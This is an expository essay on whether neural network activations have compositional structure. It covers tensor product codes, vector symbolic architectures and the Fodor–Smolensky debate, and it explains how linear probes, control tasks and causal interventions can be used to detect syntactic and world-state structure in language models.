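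Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They estimated where two models represented the latitude and longitude of cities and pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. This made the models worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only a little. Williams points out that these models only predicted text, so they should be scored on the probability they gave the text rather than the truth of their answers. He also notes that Chen and colleagues did not test whether the activations corresponded to word statistics instead. The result is good evidence that the models use a spatial arrangement, but it doesn't yet show that the arrangement is about the Earth rather than how people write about it.

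None of this distinguishes a holistic code from a compositional one, because a compositional code also produces a pattern of relations. In the simplest code of the last section, each activation is a sum of one vector per slot. That code could represent the four sentences "cats chase dogs", "horses chase dogs", "horses chase snakes" and "cats chase snakes". If the two chaser vectors are 3 apart and the two object vectors are 4 apart in a perpendicular direction, the four activations form a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and diagonals of 5. This gives the same six distances as cat, dog, brick and rock in network A. A researcher who had only the distances might conclude that each sentence gets its meaning from its relations to the other three, even though those relations result from adding the vectors for its parts.

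Distances can even reveal such parts. For any four activations p, q, r and s, in that order around the figure,

|p − q|² + |q − r|² + |r − s|² + |s − p|² − |p − r|² − |q − s|² = |p − q + r − s|².

The right-hand side is zero exactly when p − q equals s − r, which here means replacing horses with cats changes the activation in the same way whether the prey is dogs or snakes. In the example, the left-hand side is 9 + 16 + 9 + 16 − 25 − 25 = 0. So if two networks have the same distances and one represents sentences as sums, the other does too.

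## How a vector can carry parts in an arrangement

The simplest way to put several parts into one activation is to add their vectors. Most research on what activations represent assumes something like this. The linear representation hypothesis says that a network has a vector for each concept, and that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present in the input. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "dogs jump". If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the vector for the sentence is (2.6, 1.5). Some versions of the hypothesis also multiply each concept's vector by a weight, which might reflect how confident the network is that the concept applies.

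Later layers can read the concepts back out of such a sum, usually by taking dot products, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. If the concept vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of the activation with the vector for "dogs" roughly equals the weight of "dogs" in the sum, because the other concepts contribute almost nothing. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions, so the sum can include concepts from a large set.

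### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, and that "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (3, 1) and "dogs" is (2, −1). "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both get the vector (6, 2), because the order of addition doesn't matter. Later layers receive the same input for both sentences, so they can't distinguish them. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which would get the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck.

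Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network records which item goes with which property or position. They first raised it about the brain, where different cells may respond to colour and to shape, so the brain needs some way to register that the square was red and the circle blue. Giving each token its own vector, as a transformer does, solves only part of the problem, because attention mixes information from many tokens into each vector. For example, the vector at the full stop often carries information about the whole sentence. To record who chased whom, it would have to be more than a plain sum of word vectors.

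### Multiplying words by positions

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in the late 1980s, the tensor product representation. It uses one set of vectors for the fillers, here words, and another for the slots they occupy. The tensor product, written ⊗, combines a filler with its slot by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the slot's vector and arranging the products in a grid. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

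For example, let the subject slot be (1, 1, 0), the verb slot (1, 1, 1) and the object slot (1, 2, 1). The words keep the vectors they had above. Each grid then has two rows and three columns:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| chase ⊗ verb | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 2, 4, 2 | −1, −2, −1 |
| **Sum: cats chase dogs** | **6, 8, 5** | **2, 1, 0** |
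| dogs ⊗ subject | 2, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| chase ⊗ verb | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| cats ⊗ object | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 2 |
| **Sum: dogs chase cats** | **6, 7, 4** | **2, 4, 3** |

The two sentences now have different codes. Their first columns are both (6, 2), the sum of the word vectors, because all three slot vectors happen to begin with 1. The other two columns encode the order.

To find the subject, subtract the third column from the first. For "cats chase dogs" this gives (6 − 5, 2 − 0) = (1, 2), which is the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats" it gives (6 − 4, 2 − 3) = (2, −1), which is "dogs". The second column minus the first gives the object in the same way. This procedure is called unbinding, and it works for any words. Subtracting the third column from the first amounts to multiplying the grid by the vector u = (1, 0, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject slot and 0 with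 the other two. In general, if the fillers are f₁, f₂, … and their slots are s₁, s₂, …, then

(f₁ ⊗ s₁ + f₂ ⊗ s₂ + …) u = f₁(s₁ · u) + f₂(s₂ · u) + …

and every term disappears except the filler of the slot that u picks out.

Nobody expects a trained network to lay out its activations in tidy grids. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more flexible version, in which the activation is

h = W(f₁ ⊗ s₁ + f₂ ⊗ s₂ + …) + b

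Here W is a matrix that turns the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. W can stretch and rotate the code until no pattern is visible in the numbers. But as long as W loses no information, we can subtract b, reverse W and unbind as before. All these steps are linear, so a single linear formula recovers the subject from h, whatever the verb and object are.

Exact unbinding requires the slot vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the verb slot were (2, 3, 1), the sum of the subject and object slots. Any vector u that has a dot product of 1 with the subject slot and 0 with the object slot would also have a dot product of 1 with the verb slot, so unbinding the subject would return "cats" plus "chase". Two different sentences could also share a code. If "horses" is (0, 1), "follow" is (4, 2) and "snakes"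 is (1, −2), then "horses follow snakes" gets the same code as "cats chase dogs", with 9, 14, 5 in the first row and 3, 3, 0 in the second.

Slot vectors with three entries allow at most three independent slots. With more slots, unbinding can still work approximately if the slots are close to perpendicular. Suppose all slot vectors have length one and any two of them have a dot product of 0.1. Multiplying the code for "cats chase dogs" by the subject slot itself gives "cats" plus a tenth of "chase" and a tenth of "dogs", which is (1.5, 2.0). The result is inexact but much closer to "cats" than to the other two words, so a system that picks the nearest word in its vocabulary will still be right. The errors grow as more slots are filled and as more words share the same space.

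### One vector per word, or one per pair

Another way to solve the binding problem is to keep plain addition and make the concepts more specific. The network would have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated vector for cats-as-object, and "cats chase dogs" would be the sum of cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object. With 10,000 words and 20 slots, this pair code needs 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 vectors. A tensor product code needs only 10,020, one for each word and each slot, plus a shared matrix W. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to store so many separate pairs, as do Zhang and McCoy (2026) in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

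A large model could store a separate vector for each word-role pair, since 200,000 vectors of 768 numbers come to about 154 million numbers and large models have billions of parameters. The bigger problem is that the network would have to learn each pair separately. If "aardvark" had appeared in the training text only as a subject, the network would have no basis for choosing the vector for aardvark-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-as-agent and John-as-patient have the same problem. A tensor product code multiplies the same aardvark vector by a vector for the object slot, so a system that can represent an aardvark chasing a dog can also represent a dog chasing an aardvark.

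However, the formula guarantees this only if the word vectors have few entries compared with the number of words in the vocabulary. If each vector has 38 entries and W discards nothing, a word's contribution as an object is a linear function of its contribution as a subject. Once we know both contributions for 38 words whose vectors are linearly independent, we can calculate the object contribution of each of the other 9,962 words from its subject contribution. But if all 10,000 word vectors are linearly independent, which requires 10,000 entries per vector, a suitable W can assign any contribution to any pair, and the formula reproduces the pair code exactly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a formula fitted to a network's activations could hide a pair code in this way, so they also test their formulas on pairs they left out of the fitting.

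With a fixed list of slots, there is another way to write a tensor product code, using one matrix for each slot:

h = A(cats) + B(chase) + C(dogs) + b

Multiplying a word's vector by the matrix A has the same effect as multiplying it by the subject slot and then applying W, and B and C do the same for the verb and the object. Wattenberg and Viégas call this scheme additive matrix binding. They point out that it resembles attention, which also multiplies vectors by learned matrices and adds the results. The resemblance is imperfect because networks also apply nonlinear steps and each attention matrix can pass on only part of a vector. They are more doubtful about tensor products, which they say have no obvious counterpart in today's networks. But since the two formulas agree whenever the slots are fixed, a network that never multiplies a word vector by a slot vector could still produce activations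 that fit the tensor product formula.

### Nested structures and vectors of fixed length

Subject, verb and object slots alone are not enough for Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-clause sentence "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", since they don't record which woman is loved. In a tensor product code, a whole clause can be the filler of a further slot:

(John ⊗ subject + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ object) ⊗ first + (Bill ⊗ subject + hates ⊗ verb + Sally ⊗ object) ⊗ second

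Unbinding the first clause and then its object gives "Mary". The only addition needed is two vectors for the clauses. Smolensky also nests structures inside single clauses. In the version Aydede describes, one combines "loves" and "Mary" into a predicate, puts the predicate in its own slot, and then adds "John" in the remaining slot.

Each level of nesting multiplies the length of the code by the length of a slot vector. If word vectors have two numbers and slot vectors have three, one level takes 6 numbers, two levels take 18, and ten levels take 118,098. An activation has a fixed length, so a network can only nest to a limited depth this way.

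Several researchers have designed codes, called vector symbolic architectures, that keep the length fixed. The best known are the holographic reduced representations that Tony Plate introduced in 1991. Plate's method binds two vectors of length n by circular convolution, which computes all n² products, as the tensor product does, and then adds them up in n groups. If "cats" is (1, 2) and its slot is (3, 1), the four products are 1 × 3, 1 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 1. Adding the first to the last and the second to the third gives (5, 7), which is no longer than the word vector. Because each entry is a sum of several products, unbinding returns a noisy version of the word, which the system has to compare with a stored vocabulary to identify the word. With long random vectors, the noise is usually small enough for this to work.

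Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute codes multiply the two vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the products on the diagonal of the grid. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use vectors of zeros and ones and bind two of them by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. This is also entry-by-entry multiplication if we write 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. Binding the result with one of the two vectors gives back the other. Wattenberg and Viégas note that such codes need very long vectors to work well.

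Matrices can also encode trees in vectors of a fixed length. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest representing a node with two branches as M(left) + N(right), where M and N are fixed matrices, and using the resulting vector as a branch of a larger tree. The left branch of a right branch is then multiplied by NM, and the right branch of a left branch by MN. These products generally differ, so the two positions stay distinct.

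According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the formula with W and b, given suitable fillers, slots and W. For Plate's codes, W is the matrix that sums the products in groups. So if a network's activations fit the formula, each activation is a sum of contributions that each combine a filler with a slot, as in all these architectures. But the fit isn't enough to tell which of them the network uses.

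### Whether the parts can cause anything

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products don't answer the challenge of 1988, because they don't meet their requirement that a part be present whenever the whole is. For instance, none of the three columns in the code for "cats chase dogs" is the vector for "cats", "chase" or "dogs". According to Aydede, Fodor and McLaughlin allow that such a code has constituents "in an extended sense", but they accuse Smolensky of confusing a vector that represents a structure with a vector that has one. Their main objection is that a part that isn't there can't cause anything, so the network's operations can't respond to it, and it can't explain why thought is systematic.

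A related worry is that any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. We can write (6, 2) as "cats" plus (5, 0) just as easily as "cats" plus "chase" plus "dogs". If the parts only result from a calculation we chose to do, they seem to belong to our description and not to the network.

Smolensky's reply distinguishes two levels of description. At the lower level, the network adds and multiplies numbers that have no meaning individually. At the higher level, the same process computes functions that we can describe with symbols, such as exchanging the subject and object of a sentence. The constituents belong to the higher level, where we use them to explain what the network computes, but the causes of each step are all numerical. Guarini defends Smolensky along these lines in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. Millière's *Compositionality Without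 Classical Constituency* (2022) quotes Smolensky as adding that constituents with fixed meanings can never give a complete and precise account of mental processes.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still not satisfied. This version of the reply does leave a gap, because if the constituents cause nothing, it is hard to see how they could explain anything the network does.

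But Smolensky can keep their causal powers. Suppose we change the code for "cats chase dogs" by this rule: keep the first column, replace the second with twice the first minus the third, and replace the third with twice the first minus the original second. The new second column is (12 − 5, 4 − 0) = (7, 4) and the new third column is (12 − 8, 4 − 1) = (4, 3), which gives the code for "dogs chase cats". The same rule exchanges the subject and object of every sentence in this code. It depends only on the form, like the operation on conjunctions in Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbol machine, but it never isolates "cats" or "dogs".

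Changing one of the parts also changes what happens next. If a later layer subtracts the third column from the first, its result depends only on the subject. Similarly, when someone plays a chord, the air pressure at the listener's ear is the sum of several waves, and no stretch of the combined wave is the note C. The inner ear still responds to the C, and if the pianist leaves it out, the listener hears a different chord. The split into "cats", "chase" and "dogs" differs from an arbitrary sum because the same vectors recur in other sentences and later steps respond to them, neither of which is true of the vector (5, 0).

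The objection therefore fails as a general argument that parts must be separately present to have causal influence. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin offered little argument for that claim and seem to have found it obvious. But a rule worked out by hand for a made-up code doesn't show that real networks learn such rules. In 1990 David Chalmers tried to show that they do by training a network to turn the compressed codes of active sentences directly into those of passive ones, and he regarded the result as a refutation of Fodor and McLaughlin. Aydede, writing in 1997, thought that serious technical difficulties remained. Only experiments on today's language models can settle whether they use the parts of their activations.

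### Concatenative and functional structure

*Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two ways for a representational scheme to be compositional. A scheme is concatenative if every whole literally contains its parts, as "P and Q" contains "P". A scheme is functional if general, effective and reliable procedures can build wholes out of parts and take them apart again, whether or not the wholes contain the parts.

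Van Gelder's example is a way of coding logical formulas as numbers that goes back to Kurt Gödel. If the code for "not" is 3 and the code for "P" is 5, the code for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. One can recover the parts by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3, even though the printed number contains no 5. Van Gelder also counts Smolensky's tensor products and a type of network designed by Jordan Pollack as functional. Pollack's network learns to compress three vectors into a middle layer the size of one and then reproduce all three as output. The pattern in the middle layer serves as a code for the whole, and one can feed it back in as a part of something larger.

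Functional structure is a weak requirement unless the word "general" in van Gelder's definition is read strictly. A decoder that looks sentences up in a list can be perfectly reliable, but only for the sentences on that list. Factoring a Gödel number works even for formulas nobody has written down before, but it takes a long calculation. Unbinding a tensor product is both general and simple, since one fixed linear formula works for every sentence and networks compute linear formulas at every layer. An activation that fits the tensor product formula therefore has much more structure than the definition requires.

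Aydede argues that the difference between the two kinds matters less than both sides thought. A formal language can be written in different notations, and whoever provides one must specify which physical marks count as which symbol. The criteria can be as complicated as one likes, provided that no mark counts as two symbols. Under Van Gelder's own definition, some "part or feature" of the whole must count as the constituent. If "first column minus third column equals (1, 2)" is an acceptable feature, then the code for "cats chase dogs" contains "cats" and is concatenative after all.

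Multiplying the code for "cats chase dogs" by the three unbinding vectors gives the columns (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), which are the three words side by side. So when the slots are independent and W discards nothing, a tensor product is a concatenation written in different axes. The choice of axes matters little in a transformer, because its layers read the residual stream through learned matrices that can undo any change of axes. Rotating all the activations in a model and adjusting those matrices to match would leave its behaviour unchanged, apart from small effects of the normalisation steps in some designs. Whether "cats" has its own block of entries therefore depends on the axes we use to write the vector.

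The question has more substance in a brain, because neurons have physical locations. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned 25 people while they read sentences such as "the dog chased the man". They found one region whose activity varied with who was acting and a neighbouring region whose activity varied with who was acted upon, which suggests a code with a separate place for each. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalysed the scans by modelling the activity in each region as a sum of two patterns, one for each participant in the sentence. If a region contained information about only one participant, adding the other to the model should not improve its predictions. They concluded that the two patterns overlap in space. The evidence is weak, because decoding accuracy was typically only one or two percentage points above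 the 25 per cent expected by chance, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

A language model's activations can also be functional without being concatenative under any choice of axes, because they have too little room to store every word separately in full detail. Dividing an activation of 768 numbers into 20 independent slots leaves only 38 numbers for each word, while GPT-2 uses all 768 to represent a single token when it first reads it. An activation that carries a whole sentence must therefore drop much of the detail about each word or let the slots overlap. If they overlap so much that they are no longer independent, no choice of axes will separate the words completely, and unbinding will return each word with traces of the others. Smolensky expected something like this in 1988, when he proposed, under the name limitivism, that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but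 in practice realise them only approximately. Such an activation has parts to a degree, which one can measure by how often a fixed procedure recovers the right word from sentences it was not fitted to.

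## What probes can show about structure, and how much the probe supplies

Unbinding works on a tensor product code because we know the slot vectors used to build it. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network arranges its activations, so researchers learn the recovery procedure from examples. They collect activations for many sentences, label each one with the information they are looking for, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained.

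A linear probe gives each possible label a probability by the formula

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the activation and the matrix A has one row for each label. The probe takes the dot product of each row with h, adds a constant from b, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences left out of the training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe on 39,832 sentences to recognise 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. It labelled 97.2 per cent of the words in new sentences correctly.

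### Reading a tree from distances

A part of speech is a property of a single word, while sentence structure consists of relations between words. Linguists often represent these relations as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb, so each is one link from "chase" and two links from the other.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between activations mirror distances in the tree. Their structural probe is a single matrix B, trained on sentences that people have parsed by hand so that, for every pair of words i and j,

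‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between word i and word j.

For a new sentence, the probe computes all these squared distances, then finds the set of links that connects every word and has the smallest total.

Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 9) for "cats", (2, 1, 0) for "chase" and (2, 2, 9) for "dogs", where the third entry records whether the word names an animal. The squared distance between "cats" and "dogs" is 2, while each noun's squared distance from the verb is 82, so a tree built from the raw distances would link the two nouns. If B keeps only the first two entries, the squared distance from each noun to the verb falls to 1 and the one between the nouns stays at 2, which matches the sentence's tree. Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras's theorem. If all links have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the squared distance between the ends of a path of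 k links is k.

Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for ELMo and for Google's transformer BERT. They found none for their baselines, which included ELMo's initial word vectors and two simple methods of adding information from neighbouring words. So the trees didn't come from the probe alone. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows trees for sentences such as "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", in which a reader must connect "was" with "chef" although "store" is much closer.

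Even a perfect structural probe can't show who chases whom, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same distances between the same words in their parse trees. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, but depth doesn't help either, since both nouns are one step below the verb. A later design, the polar probe, also uses the direction of the difference between two words' vectors to identify the type of link, such as subject or object.

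Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) re-examined both kinds of probe in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained the probes on activations that 11,827 English sentences from the web produced in BERT and in two newer models with seven billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and Llama 2. They then tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones that varied one difficulty at a time.

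The distance between two words had a large effect on accuracy. When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words was enough to reduce accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Depth also mattered. For links ten levels down in the tree, the probes did no better than raw distances between activations. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to "cat", more so when the two nouns matched in number. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", it did best on the most deeply nested pair, "fox" and "protects", which are next to each other.

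Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes learned a bias towards neighbours because most links in the training sentences join adjacent words. The models may also encode syntax in a way that a linear probe distorts, or they may get some structures wrong themselves. But the probes still did far better than a baseline that used only word distance, and the predictability of the words made little difference. So the probes pick up more than word order and which words usually occur together, though they rely on word order more than a parser should.

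### Game boards, beakers and conjunctions

Researchers also use probes to look for the situation that a text describes. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested language models on short texts about changing situations, such as instructions for draining and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. Their probes could often recover a beaker's contents after several steps, even when the text never stated them. They also combined activations from two versions of a text, one in which the first beaker was empty and one in which the second was. The model then tended to continue the text as though both beakers were empty.

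A better-known experiment used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board, and then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer were accurate, but linear probes were much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, and no linear formula can calculate a piece's colour from whether it is "mine" or "theirs" and whose turn it is. The original linear probes therefore did poorly because of the choice of labels.

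Both groups edited the activations to change a square, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This suggests that the network has a separately editable component for each square. But a separate probe for each square does not show that "mine" on one square has anything in common with "mine" on another. The network could use a pair code, with an unrelated vector for every combination of square and owner.

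Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) reports that these probes often learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built more varied data sets and found directions in activation space that generalised better. Shifting activations along these directions made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

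Jane Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, extended this work to sentences joined by "and". They found that the truth value of each half can be decoded independently of the truth value of the whole, and that intervening on one half affects the truth value of the whole. For example, "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false because its second half is false. If a model combines the truth values as logic requires, changing the second from false to true should make the whole sentence true, while changing the first from true to false should leave it false.

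This is evidence of a very simple kind of composition, since the value of the whole depends on the values of the parts. Swapping the propositions joined by "and" doesn't change the truth value, so the experiment can't show whether models record which proposition goes where. And "Paris is in France" has the same truth value as "Rome is in Italy", so a component that holds only the truth value leaves out nearly all of the sentence's content. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) developed probes for propositions such as "Greg is a nurse" in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* to capture more of that content.

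### How much the probe learns by itself

An activation computed from a sentence can't contain more information about the sentence's structure than the sentence does. A full parser could produce an excellent tree from the words alone, but nobody would conclude that the string of letters represents a tree. A powerful enough probe may be parsing the activations in the same way. As Stanford NLP puts it, a probe shows only whether a model encodes syntax in a way that this probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

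Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

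They made a similar control for predicting which word each word depends on. It randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table gives some of their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. A bilinear probe is a linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
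|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the larger probes recognised parts of speech almost equally well, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units was also very good at memorising random labels. On dependencies, it did slightly better on the random rules than on real English. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one, can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the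 word.

A probe trained to recognise a relation between words can also memorise the words themselves. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to decide whether one word names a broader category than another, as "animal" does for "dog". Its accuracy was above 90 per cent when the narrower word had appeared in its training data, but below 60 per cent, close to chance, when both words were new.

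Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that they are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. An activation usually identifies its word, and the random label depends only on the word, so the activation already contains the information the probe needs to predict the label. The method the paper introduces scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper suggested that this method learns less by itself than ordinary probes do.

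Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels needs a long message even if its final accuracy is high. This measure treats the probe's contribution as a matter of degree, which seems right because no sharp line separates reading information from computing it.

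High selectivity does not rule out surface cues, though. A probe that learns only that neighbouring words are usually linked will do fairly well on real dependencies and badly on the random rules, so it will have high selectivity without having found a tree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore puts it too strongly when it claims that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the activations genuinely encode the property. A control for word order has to keep the word order and randomise something else.

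*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The equivalent for the structural probe would be to compare only word pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence.

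### Information, use and error

A network may not use the information a probe finds in its activations, even if the probe added none of it. Harding (2023) argues in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a pattern of activations represents a property, for a given task, only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

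Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the conditions with a puzzle about two pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair are either the same or different, and the task is to say whether this relation is the same for both pairs. A simple program compares the pictures within each pair, then checks whether the two results match. Suppose the second pair shows two faces. The program's variable for that pair carries information about whether the faces have the same expression, and the program uses the variable to reach its answer. If both faces are smiling and we set the variable to "different", it misrepresents them, and the program gives the wrong answer.

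Probes test only whether a network's activations contain certain information, but interventions provide evidence that the network uses it. When researchers edited the Othello network's activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the new board, which wouldn't have happened if the later layers didn't use the edited information. The structural probe does not provide this kind of evidence. The distances between a network's word activations might be tree-like as a by-product of something else, with no later step that depends on them.

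Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, found that probes can read information from a network's activations that the network doesn't seem to use. They showed image networks pictures from 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Linear probes trained on some of the classes could recognise the same layout or shape in classes they had never seen, and removing one of these constituents from an activation left the others readable. Removing a constituent should also have made it impossible to identify the classes that depend on it, but it did not. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the single most prominent direction for each concept, so the networks may have relied on what was left. Still, the probing tests alone would have made a researcher much more confident that the networks worked with constituents.

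The condition about misrepresentation is more controversial. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that in Fred Dretske's theory, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were the same as carrying information, error would be impossible. Harding adds the condition because correct representations should explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither kind of representation explains anything alone.

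The condition helps interpret a probe's mistakes. When a probe links "moves" to "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves", either the probe has misread the activations or the model has misrepresented the sentence. If the model has misrepresented the sentence, it should also tend to answer "the cat" when asked what moves. If it answers "the mouse", the probe has probably misread the activations.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

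Interventions were meant to solve the problem of powerful probes, but they can also supply the structure they are used to detect. An intervention edits an activation and tests whether the output changes exactly as it would if the network were running a given program. Editing one of the program's variables requires a map from activations to those variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can supply the structure even when the output changes as predicted.

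A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how. It solves the puzzle about two pairs with two internal units, where 1 means "same" and 0 means "different". The first unit stores the result for the first pair, and the second stores the final answer, which the output copies. Neither unit stores the result for the second pair, but we can work it out, because it is 1 exactly when the two units are equal.

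Suppose the items in the first pair are the same and those in the second are different, so the units hold 1 and 0 and the output is 0. We now want to change the result for the second pair to "same". With both results "same", the answer should be 1, so our map puts 1 in the second unit and the output changes to 1, as the simple program predicts. Every edit of this sort will succeed because the map calculates the final answer and writes it where the output will copy it. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the circuit never compares two separate results.

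Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen in almost any network. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has an activation that leads to each possible output. The network must also solve the task and be large enough to match the program's steps. Under these conditions, any program that solves the task can be matched to the network by a reversible map, so that edits to the network's activations have the same effects as the corresponding edits to the program's variables. Because every input has its own activation, the map can work like a lookup table. It assigns each activation the variable values the program would have for that input, and sends each edited combination of values to an activation that leads to the right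 output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their program has a variable for the order in which the names appear. They used the map to move that variable's value from one sentence's activations to another's, and measured how often the network's answer changed as the program predicted. With a flexible non-linear map, this rate reached 100 per cent in untrained language models with random weights. It was also high in fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

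The result of this kind of test therefore depends on which maps we allow. Linear maps are much more restrictive. In a model with 410 million parameters, their score rose with the model's performance during training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This fits the idea that linear maps detect something the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. Allowing only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes in other ways, but without some restriction the test can't show what the network has learned.

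Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a list of symbols non-linearly, giving each symbol a direction and each position a different order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it. A linear map is therefore a reasonable default for language models, though future evidence could change that.

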